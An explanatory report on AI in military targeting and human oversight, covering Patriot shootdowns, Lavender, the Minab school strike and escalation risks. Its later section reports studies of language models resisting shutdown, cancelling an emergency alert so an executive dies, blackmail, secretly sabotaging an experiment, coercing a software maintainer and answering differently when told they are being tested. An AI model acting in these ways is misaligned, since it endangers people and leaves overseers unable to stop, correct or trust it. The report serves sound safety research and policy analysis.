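On 2 April 2003, two Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew a U.S. Navy F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, The Register (2004) reported. The Patriot system had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. Central Command found that operators at two batteries and a command centre all made the same mistake, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database.

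Adding reviewers to a decision helps less if they all rely on the same information. Three independent reviewers who each miss one error in five would all miss the same error less than 1 per cent of the time. If all three rely on one faulty radar track, they could all miss the error nearly 20 per cent of the time.

American Patriot units fired at nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft during the invasion, so the Tornado was the only object they engaged as an anti-radiation missile.

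Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the same period, over 4,000 for each enemy missile that Patriot engaged. Two shootdowns in 41,000 missions is an error rate of about one in 20,000, which would be excellent for most classifiers. Yet 18 per cent of the American engagements were wrong, because friendly missions so far outnumbered enemy missiles. The same imbalance produces many false detections when a drone searches for 20 trucks among 1,000 objects. Keeping wrong engagements to 1 per cent while still hitting nine missiles would have required an error rate of about one in 450,000 missions.

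Patriot's classification rules were hand-written, so a weapon can kill people on its own side without machine learning or a badly chosen reward. An engineer can read a hand-written rule that is too broad and narrow it directly, which is an advantage over a neural network's weights.

Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but that the crews' training did not cover this. The training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army often gave key posts to inexperienced soldiers. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

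The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over a battery. More control alone would not have been enough, since operators had agreed with the computer in both cases. They also needed information that could have shown them the computer was wrong, and the board separately called for better IFF and better data links between units.

### Why people accept a wrong answer

Hawley defines automation bias as "unwarranted over-reliance on automation". People with this bias may stop monitoring a machine properly, or accept its recommendations without thinking.

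*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with more than 500 people. Participants saw a quick series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it was an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they changed their answers more often than not. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

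The participants were not trained targeting officers, and they saw the pictures too briefly to be sure what they remembered. But the Patriot crew also had to decide quickly, with little evidence of their own. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC says people trust systems more when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry, as most soldiers are (Gault 2026, *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*).

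Experience with AI also affects how much people rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) describes an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI slightly distrusted it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers respond similarly, a short introductory course could make them more likely to over-rely on AI.

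Hawley warns against putting too much blame on the Patriot operators, who did what the Army had trained them to do. Trusting a machine that is usually right is also reasonable. Crews that rejected every classification would have saved both aircraft but let nine ballistic missiles through. The operators lacked a way to tell which classifications deserved less trust, such as a report of an anti-radiation missile on a route that friendly aircraft used to fly home.

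### What is known about Lavender

Israel's military has used software to recommend targets in Gaza since the war began in October 2023. According to Common Dreams, a system called the Gospel lists buildings and another called Lavender lists people. Lavender reportedly gave people a score based on how closely their data resembled that of known militants. An officer had to authorise each attack, so Lavender was decision-support software.

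Most of what is publicly known comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation based on interviews with anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. It contains three figures that other outlets have often repeated:

| Published figure | Basis | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 37,000 people listed | Officers' accounts | How many of them the military attacked |
| About 10 per cent of the list wrong | A manual check of several hundred names, according to officers | How the checkers decided who was really a militant |
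| About 20 seconds per review | One officer's description of their own practice | How long other officers took |

Even if the manual check was done well, its result is imprecise. If the sample contained 300 names and 30 were wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from 7 to 14 per cent, or about 2,600 to 5,100 people on a list of 37,000. A bigger uncertainty is whom the checkers counted as a militant. If they counted police officers or civil servants who worked for Hamas as militants, the share of people on the list whom the law protects from attack would be higher than 10 per cent.

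The Israeli military disputes the investigation. It told the Guardian in April 2024 that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives, and it described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it also says the computer's output is only advisory and people make the key decisions. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender existed. Gault writes that the military admitted it did not vet the lists thoroughly, but the admission came from the anonymous officers.

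Both sides therefore agree that people approved the strikes but disagree about how carefully those people checked. The officers said the army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence behind a name, and one called the human role a "rubber stamp". Records showing how long each review took and how many names officers rejected would do much to settle the question, but the military has not published any.

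### How many errors get through review

Suppose a list contains *N* names, a fraction *e* of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a fraction *d* of the wrong ones. If reviewers approve everyone who is correctly listed, then

wrong approvals = *Ne*(1 − *d*)

share of approvals that are wrong = *e*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *ed*)

For a list of 37,000 names with a 10 per cent error rate, the results are:

| Errors that reviewers catch | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that are wrong |
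|---|---|---|
| None | 3,700 | 10.0% |
| 20 per cent | 2,960 | 8.2% |
| 50 per cent | 1,850 | 5.3% |
| 90 per cent | 370 | 1.1% |

Reviewers would have to catch about 91 per cent of the errors to bring the share of wrong approvals down to 1 per cent.

The officer who described the 20-second review said it was meant to make sure the target was male. That check can catch a woman listed by mistake but not a man. If women made up a tenth of the errors, even a perfect check of this kind would catch only that tenth and let the other 3,330 wrong names through.

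A more careful review takes far more time. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours. At half an hour a name, the work would take 18,500 hours, or about 46 days for 50 officers working eight hours a day. An army that cannot spare those officers could shorten the list by raising the score required to get on it. One officer quoted by Fortune (2024) described pressure to lengthen the list, saying that "once you go automatic, target generation goes crazy".

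These figures count approvals, not deaths. The military may not have attacked everyone it approved, and an attack can kill people who were never on the list. Officers told +972 Magazine that it was easier to bomb targets in their family homes. If such a strike kills a correctly identified militant and four of his relatives, the list's error rate does not include the relatives' deaths.

### A school on an American target list

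In February 2024, the U.S. military said publicly for the first time that machine learning had helped it identify targets for particular strikes, according to Airwars. The software came from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began with image recognition. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that two years later the Pentagon relied on the project's successor, the Maven Smart System, to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons for them.

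On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. The Pentagon investigated the strike and AI's role in it. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reported that officials would not publish the results until after the November elections at the earliest. Most of what is known about the findings comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg.

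By their account, the error began in the main American targeting database. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the database still listed the site as military. Some analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database. Maven took in the old classification and eventually recommended the site as a target for the first day.

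The New York Times reported that targeting officers used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But commercial images from 2018 show painted walls and a football pitch. The officers' images may have been less clear, or nobody may have looked at them for signs of a school.

Some officers expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, although the investigators did not explain why in their account. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The officers and Palantir may each have assumed that the other was checking the data.

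Many commentators have asked whether people or AI caused the strike on a school in Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former officials who blame outdated data that people maintained. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points to earlier American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and 10 civilians in 2021. These are good reasons to doubt that the error required AI. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can still amplify existing failures, even if it did not create the faulty intelligence.

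The pace of the campaign supports that argument. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Defense One (2026) concluded that Maven let targeting move faster than people could validate it. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. Over a 50-hour week, one person could have spent three minutes on each of 1,000 targets, compared with 30 minutes for a team of ten. Nobody from the team reviewed the school, and the rules did not require them to.

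Better image recognition would not necessarily have prevented the strike. Pentagon data from 2024 put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. Even perfect recognition would have helped only if someone had set up the system to compare new images with the old classification and stop the strike if they did not match.

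Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision in the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, since American policy requires people to select targets, but this doesn't show what that person checked. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission faulted the United States for not doing everything feasible to verify the target, a duty that applies whether or not software recommended the target.

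### One flaw in a thousand weapons

Besides catching individual errors, human approval is also meant to stop an error from repeating. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) uses "damage potential" to mean the harm an autonomous system could do before a person corrects it. A weapon that doesn't need human approval could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Weapons running the same software could all fail at once, which Scharre warns could lead to "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side.

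Suppose an army sends out 1,000 drones, and each has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking friendly vehicles for enemy ones. If the failures are independent, about ten drones will fail, and more than 25 almost never will. If the failures all come from one shared flaw that has a 1 per cent chance of appearing, there is a 99 per cent chance that no drones fail and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten failures in both cases, so a safety test that measured only the average would miss the difference.

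One reply is that people can share a flaw too. Patriot crews had the same training and trusted the same software, and operators in three places misidentified the F/A-18. The investigations had not corrected the underlying problems in the ten days between the two shootdowns. But commanders had time to intervene between launches, whereas a thousand drones with a shared flaw could do all their damage in minutes.

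Scharre treats the person who authorises each attack as a natural fail-safe. How well this safeguard works depends on how well the person can recognise a failure. If reviewers catch only 20 per cent of errors, they slow a faulty system down but still approve most of its mistakes. The delay gives commanders more time to notice a repeated mistake, provided that someone examines the results of each strike before the next one.

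Armies can also limit the damage without requiring a person to approve every shot, by launching fewer weapons at once, restricting each one to a small area, or running different software on different groups. Scharre accepts that such limits may make simple weapons manageable, but argues that testing can never rule out every failure in a complex one. Different software helps only if the versions fail in different ways, and models trained on the same pictures may fail in the same way.

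Semafor suggests that autonomous weapons could be safer overall and still make deadly errors on a large scale. An army might reasonably accept a small risk of losing many vehicles at once in exchange for fewer losses on average. That tradeoff is harder to defend when civilians bear the risk, because they get none of the military benefit.

### When two systems react to each other

In a third Patriot incident in 2003, two friendly forces each treated the other as a threat. SpaceNews reported that a Patriot battery locked its radar on to an American F-16 two days after the Tornado shootdown. The Defense Science Board describes what appears to be the same incident, in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. Nobody died, and the exchange went no further.

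Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* considers what could happen if opposing sides' autonomous weapons responded to each other faster than people could follow. He calls this a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped drive American share prices down by about 9 per cent. The fall and recovery together took well under an hour.

A simple model shows why speed matters. Suppose each attack provokes *r* counterattacks on average. If *r* is 0.8, a single mistaken attack leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 attacks before the exchange ends. If *r* is 1.2, each round is larger than the last. With ten seconds between rounds, 30 rounds would pass in the five minutes commanders might need to understand what was happening. The last round would contain about 240 attacks, if the weapons had enough ammunition.

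No war has yet produced an exchange like this between autonomous weapons, so the argument rests on analogy. It also applies only to weapons that are authorized to counterattack without human approval. A defensive gun that only shoots down incoming missiles would have an *r* close to zero, because destroying a missile does not usually give the enemy a new reason to fire. Flight times also slow the process. If a drone takes ten minutes to reach its target, commanders have ten minutes to intervene, provided they can still contact it.

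Human commanders also escalate by mistake, and they do so more slowly than machines only if they take the time to check. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, but two armies at war have no common authority that could impose such a halt. Each army could limit its own weapons, for example by requiring a person's consent after every ten shots. That would stop a mistaken exchange of fire even if nobody had noticed the error. It would also stop the weapons during a real attack, so commanders would be tempted to raise the limit when they expected one.

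## Language-model agents given robots and military decisions

Unlike a classifier that labels a school as a barracks, a language model that receives messages from the officer who could stop the strike has information about that officer. Its training on human writing also covers orders, chains of command and off switches, so it can work out in words what would happen if someone cancelled its task.

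A language-model agent can meet two of the four conditions for the drone's attack in Hamilton's story once someone gives it a task and mentions who can stop it. It then has information about its operator and can predict what removing that person would achieve. The other two conditions, a harmful action within reach and a stop order that works only as a veto, depend on what engineers connect to the model.

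### A robot dog and a red button

In February 2026, Palisade Research tested whether a model would let someone switch off a robot it was controlling. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes the test, in which a robot dog had orders to patrol a room. The model received pictures from the dog's camera and sent back movement commands. Pressing a red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would turn the robot off at its next action. In 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, the model saw a person press the button and acted to prevent the shutdown.

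Only 10 trials used the real robot, so the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 60 per cent. That range includes the simulated rate, so the test doesn't show that the model was more obedient with real hardware. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it in simulation.

In Palisade's account, the model interfered with the shutdown mechanism, not with the person who pressed the button. It could do so only because the mechanism, unlike a separate power cut-off, was within the model's reach.

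### How instructions change the rate

The robot test followed a much larger study on computers. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model worked through a series of maths problems, and partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

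An instruction in the user's message to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Adding that this applied even if the task was unfinished lowered Grok 4's rate to 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent only with wording that gave the instruction priority over all others.

Models also obeyed the shutdown instruction less when it was in the system prompt, the text before the user's message where developers usually put standing rules. Schlatter and colleagues had expected them to obey it at least as well there. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that a stricter instruction raised Grok 4's rate of resistance from 93 to 97 per cent. The instruction's position probably explains this, since similar wording in the user's message almost ended the resistance. An army that wrote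 "always obey a recall" into an agent's standing rules might therefore get less obedience than one whose officers repeated it with each order.

### Ambiguous orders or self-preservation?

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions in a similar environment. They counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to save work first, so their rates are not directly comparable with Palisade's.

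| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown warning appears | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown comes before the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their trials. A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses, then repeated part of the experiment with o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with DeepMind's.

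These results show that the wording caused most of the resistance in this environment. They don't show that the clarified wording always works, because zero failures in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.3 per cent, or 30 failures in 10,000 recalls. Google DeepMind also accepts that resistance could return in a modified environment.

Another interpretation, from a reader's comment on Google DeepMind's post, is that a model may recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task but give more weight to an explicit order. In that case, each new instruction would block one unwanted tactic and leave the rest available. Palisade likewise told Live Science that ambiguity could not be the whole explanation.

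This dispute matters less for weapons. Hamilton's drone did not need a survival drive, because vetoes lowered its score. Google DeepMind similarly found that the model put its task ahead of the stop order because it treated the task as its main goal. The researchers classify this as a risk of accidents rather than of a model pursuing its own agenda, but people near an armed drone would be in the same danger.

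If the cause is ambiguity, clear priorities should help. These are easy to write for a maths test but harder to write for a war, where one officer may order a unit to hold a bridge at all costs and another may later recall it.

Thorstad gives several reasons not to conclude too much from the maths study. It was a single study of one task, nobody stood to be harmed, most of the resistance that persisted despite instructions came from one model, and clearer wording removed it in other models. The lack of harm is the strongest reason, since a model that won't abandon a maths test might still abandon an attack. The robot dog experiment adds a second task, although the same organisation ran both.

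Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz have also found models that interfere with the shutdown of *other* models. Fortune (2026) reports that the models' instructions did not stress the importance of finishing a task. The result is hard to reconcile with an earlier finding by a Google DeepMind team that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared without that emphasis. If the Berkeley and Santa Cruz finding carries over to drones, a swarm's designers would have to test whether one agent interferes when an operator recalls another.

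### The executive in the server room

Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" (models taking harmful actions to reach a goal or avoid replacement) used a fictional scenario with a life at stake. As Willison describes it in *Agentic Misalignment*, a model handles messages for an invented company and has instructions to promote American interests. An executive named Kyle, who is about to replace it with a model that has different goals, gets trapped in a server room where the heat and lack of oxygen will soon kill him. The model can cancel an automatic alert that is about to go to the emergency services.

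| Model | Share of runs in which it cancelled the alert |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0% |

Each figure comes from 100 runs, and the average is 59 per cent. Anthropic excluded models that cancelled the alert more than 1 per cent of the time when the scenario gave them no reason to let Kyle die, so simple confusion about what the tool did can't explain the high rates.

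The scenario meets all four conditions of Hamilton's story. The model learns from the messages who can stop it, and it can remove him by cancelling the alert. In its written reasoning, the model connects his death with its own survival, and it stays in service unless he acts. But the researchers wrote all four conditions into the plot. In a real weapon, the same combination would have to arise by accident or through careless design.

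Anthropic itself called the set-up "extremely contrived", according to Fortune (2025). The researchers had deliberately closed off the harmless ways for the model to reach its goal. They had also placed the important facts close together, which may have prompted the model to use them all.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticizes research on AI scheming more broadly, comparing it with earlier attempts to teach apes language. It argues that a menacing story can make an ordinary conflict between instructions look like a plot. A model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another was better might waver between them without alarming anyone. Anthropic's control runs answer part of this criticism by showing that the motive affected the model's behavior, but not how often a model would encounter such a motive outside a story.

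Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, replies that an unrealistic scenario might make models behave better than they would in real use. In the study's blackmail scenario, Claude threatened to reveal Kyle's affair in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real. VentureBeat reports that the rate was 6.5 per cent when it concluded that it was in a test. The comparison is suggestive, but those conclusions were not randomly assigned, and runs in which the model was already heading towards a refusal may have been more likely to mention a test.

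Direct safety instructions cut the blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent. The researchers left out other safeguards, such as a person or a second model checking the agent's actions. If cancelling the alert had required a person's confirmation through a separate system, the model could not have cancelled it alone.

### What newer models do

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic now thinks the earlier models behaved badly mainly because their safety training consisted of ordinary chat without tool use.

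Training an older model on scenarios very similar to the tests helped surprisingly little, reducing its failure rate from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding written reasoning about values and ethics to the training answers reduced the rate to 3 per cent. Anthropic achieved the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of the data by training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas.

A perfect score on a well-known test is limited evidence of how a model will behave in other situations. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), four newer models refused both blackmail and corporate espionage, or were refusing when they reached a length limit. The paper suggests that developers may have trained their models against these well-known scenarios. After training on similar scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero for misbehavior, but it misbehaved more often than later models in very different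 situations.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, therefore looked for new failures. In one scenario, a model working as a research assistant at an AI company objects to an experiment, but its managers go ahead with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid interference in one run, and the other ten models never did in a total of 200 runs. Those ten sometimes blocked or changed the work openly, from 2 of 20 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 13 of 20 for Claude Opus 4.6.

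These rates apply to one scenario, which the researchers had adjusted to draw out failures in particular models. In a military headquarters, a commander can overrule or replace an agent that openly refuses an order. But if the agent secretly leaves a hospital off a list of protected sites, the commander may keep approving strikes, believing the list is complete.

Lynch and colleagues also mention a case outside the laboratory, in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer to pressure him into accepting its code after he had rejected it. The agent did no physical harm, but it did try to coerce a real person who had obstructed it.

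### Choosing targets in a war game

An agent that accepts every order to stop can still recommend a terrible target. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested this with simulated air wars. In each simulation, copies of one model played six unnamed countries for 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30, ranging from diplomacy to missile strikes. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of three models, with each model's simulations divided between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

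Two of the four measures count strikes, one on purely civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and the other on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. The other two measures estimate civilian deaths. Drinkall gave each kind of target an estimated death toll based on three past attacks, such as 5 for a bridge, 86 for a refugee camp and 210 for a hospital. One measure averages these estimates over all strikes on civilian and dual-use targets, and the other averages the highest estimate from each simulation.

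| Result | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 66.7% | About 33% | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The models' differences in dual-use strikes were not statistically significant, and in the number of civilian strikes, only LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 differed significantly. Average estimated deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a test of only a few turns would have missed the worst choices.

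The six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation. Five of the 30 options were strikes on civilian targets, so random choice would have produced about 42 such strikes. Even LLaMA-3.1 therefore avoided most of the strikes expected by chance. However, a single deliberate strike on a refugee camp would be a serious crime, so a model's conduct is not acceptable just because it orders fewer strikes than random choice would.

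Drinkall acknowledges that the list may have encouraged violence, since half the options were strikes. The study also has no human players for comparison, and all three models are now old. Another limit is that the list stated what each target was. An officer could immediately reject a recommendation labeled "refugee camp", but a model with perfect legal judgment could still have recommended the school in Minab, because the database listed it as a military site.

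### Different answers under observation

Armed forces may want to test a model's judgment before buying the model. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, shows why the results could mislead them. In the experiment, 20 recent models played the role of a national leader and rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The questions varied the chance of success, public support, economic cost, and civilian and military casualties. Half of the questions began with a sentence telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values.

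Across 12,800 answers, that sentence lowered the average score from 20.72 to 7.29. Every model's score fell, by 5 to 27 points. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12. This change happened mostly because success and public support counted for less. The evidence that civilian casualties counted for more was weak.

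This is better evidence than the blackmail comparison, because the researcher controlled which questions included the sentence. But the sentence both announced a test and named human values, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The task was also much simpler than real military planning.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model more cautious. In Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment, Gemini's reasoning sometimes described the shutdown message as part of a puzzle it was supposed to solve. This idea appeared in 89 per cent of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply despite an advance instruction. Testers therefore can't correct for the effect by assuming that real behaviour will always be worse, and they need to compare obvious tests with realistic exercises.

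### Where armed forces use such agents

The best public evidence comes from the United States, where language models mostly support planning and intelligence work. Drinkall lists several programmes, including Thunderforge, which drafts plans and runs simulated battles for American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. NDTV reports that Claude was available on the Pentagon's classified networks and was used in operations against Iran. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool that would bring agents closer to decisions about what to strike.

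The Pentagon's use of AI is growing quickly. In *Army Pioneers Use of Generative AI “Data Minutes” for Multi-Domain Missions*, Siegel cites a Pentagon official who said that the department had gained about 1.42 million AI users in a year, an increase of 1,775 per cent. That implies growth from about 80,000 users to 1.5 million. Most users of a military chatbot have no part in targeting, so the increase reflects familiarity with AI more than danger.

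The Pentagon told Bloomberg, as cited by NDTV, that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. But witnesses warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If an agent offers new targets within seconds, officers can easily end up rushing their reviews, as reported from Gaza.

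At least one language-model system has already released a weapon in a test. On 18 February 2026, Scout AI (2026), an American start-up, published a demonstration of its Fury system directing a ground vehicle and several drones in California. Jacobs reports in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* that a model with more than 100 billion parameters turned a commander's order into a plan and assigned tasks to smaller models on the vehicle and the drones. They found an unarmed truck, and one drone destroyed it with an explosive charge, without human intervention during the attack.

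The company had four Pentagon contracts and expected the system to need at least another year of development before deployment. It also says the software follows rules of engagement. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* adds that Fury submits its plan for human approval before carrying it out, then adjusts the plan as the mission proceeds.

Requiring approval for a plan gives weaker protection than requiring it for each strike. Suppose an officer approves an attack on a truck in a field, but the truck drives into a village. According to New Atlas, Fury can devise ways around obstacles that its code does not specifically cover. Following the truck might count as a sensible adjustment, although the officer never agreed to an attack in a village. A lock that also required consent for any change of target or place would prevent this.

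Recalling the drone during the mission would also test control better than having it destroy a parked truck. The testers could send the recall when the drone was close to its target, after earlier orders had stressed the importance of success. That would reproduce the conflict that caused trouble in the maths experiments, but on the hardware that would carry the weapon.

### Fuel, ammunition and the limits of a rogue weapon

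Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that if such a weapon escaped control, it would still depend on people for fuel, ammunition and maintenance. They conclude that a single rogue machine would be more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe. Their argument is convincing for a small attack drone, which carries one warhead and can fly only until its battery or fuel runs out.

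The limit is looser for other weapons. Ammunition restricts the number of strikes but not the deaths from each one. In Minab, for example, two missiles killed more than 150 people. A ground-based gun with mains power needs less fuel and could go months between shots. Limiting each weapon also does little against a flaw shared by a whole fleet.

The argument also assumes that crews stop supplying the weapon when it goes wrong, but they can do so only after they notice the fault. If a system starts with *m* warheads and crews deliver *r* more each day, it can use up to *m* + *rt* warheads in the *t* days before anyone discovers the fault. With 20 warheads at the start and 20 more a day, a fault that goes unnoticed for three days makes 80 available. An agent that concealed its actions, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in some simulations, could increase *t*.

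A planning agent needs no ammunition of its own, because officers who accept its recommendations supply the aircraft, missiles and fuel. Its mistakes can also provoke an enemy, who would counterattack with their own weapons. Supply limits therefore work best against a machine that people already know is out of control. Armies could strengthen these limits by keeping the release of fuel and ammunition under a separate system that the agent cannot command.

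Dubber and Lazar worry most about software that attacks other computers, because it can copy itself and strike again without fuel or munitions. They expect states to aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water supplies. In 2025 they found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They considered the final stage of an attack, deciding what to do inside a captured network, the hardest to automate.

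Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that American models such as ChatGPT have greatly strengthened Iranian cyber operations. An agent acting alone would still need computers to run on, which defenders could disconnect. That may become harder, since Anthropic says its experiments suggest that small models could be only months from copying themselves onto devices such as smart ovens. Cyberattacks kill less directly than missiles do. For example, a power cut at a hospital kills patients only if the backup generators also fail.

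## What national and international rules require, and which failures they address

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Armies that use them must follow the general law of war, and some governments have added policies. AI companies have set a few limits by contract. In September 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a non-binding text, and in November they gave themselves two more years to develop it. The newer rules focus on weapons that select a target without a person and do much less about software that recommends targets to officers.

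### The American directive

The United States first adopted Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a later version of the directive, took effect on 25 January 2023. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Just Security noted that the update was still pending in July. The deadline was 3 September, so parts of the 2023 wording may already be out of date.

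The 2023 rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense reported that it added ethical principles, and a flowchart and a working group to help officials, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

The directive's central rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that "appropriate" is a flexible term, because the American government thinks different weapons and situations need different amounts of judgment. People can exercise that judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, even if they don't control it by hand. A drone that searches for trucks by itself could therefore comply if a commander understood the drone and chose its search area sensibly.

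Most weapons that select their own targets need two senior approvals on top of ordinary testing and legal review. The under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must then approve it before it is fielded. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these senior reviews in cases of urgent military need.

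Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews. Supervised weapons are also exempt if they target equipment and not people, and either defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks or protect deployed drones. The last exemption is for weapons, such as jammers, that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

A Patriot battery would probably be exempt however its crew ran it. It counts as semi-autonomous if the crew approves each shot, and as a defensive weapon if it fires automatically under supervision. Yet Patriot batteries killed three coalition airmen in 2003. The exemption makes sense for a ship with seconds to stop a missile, but it applies regardless of the danger these weapons pose to friendly aircraft, leaving only the ordinary tests and legal review to identify that danger.

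The testing rules deal most directly with accidents. They are meant to reduce failures that could cause an "unintended engagement". In the 2012 wording quoted by FAS, this means force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Testers must check that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who takes countermeasures.

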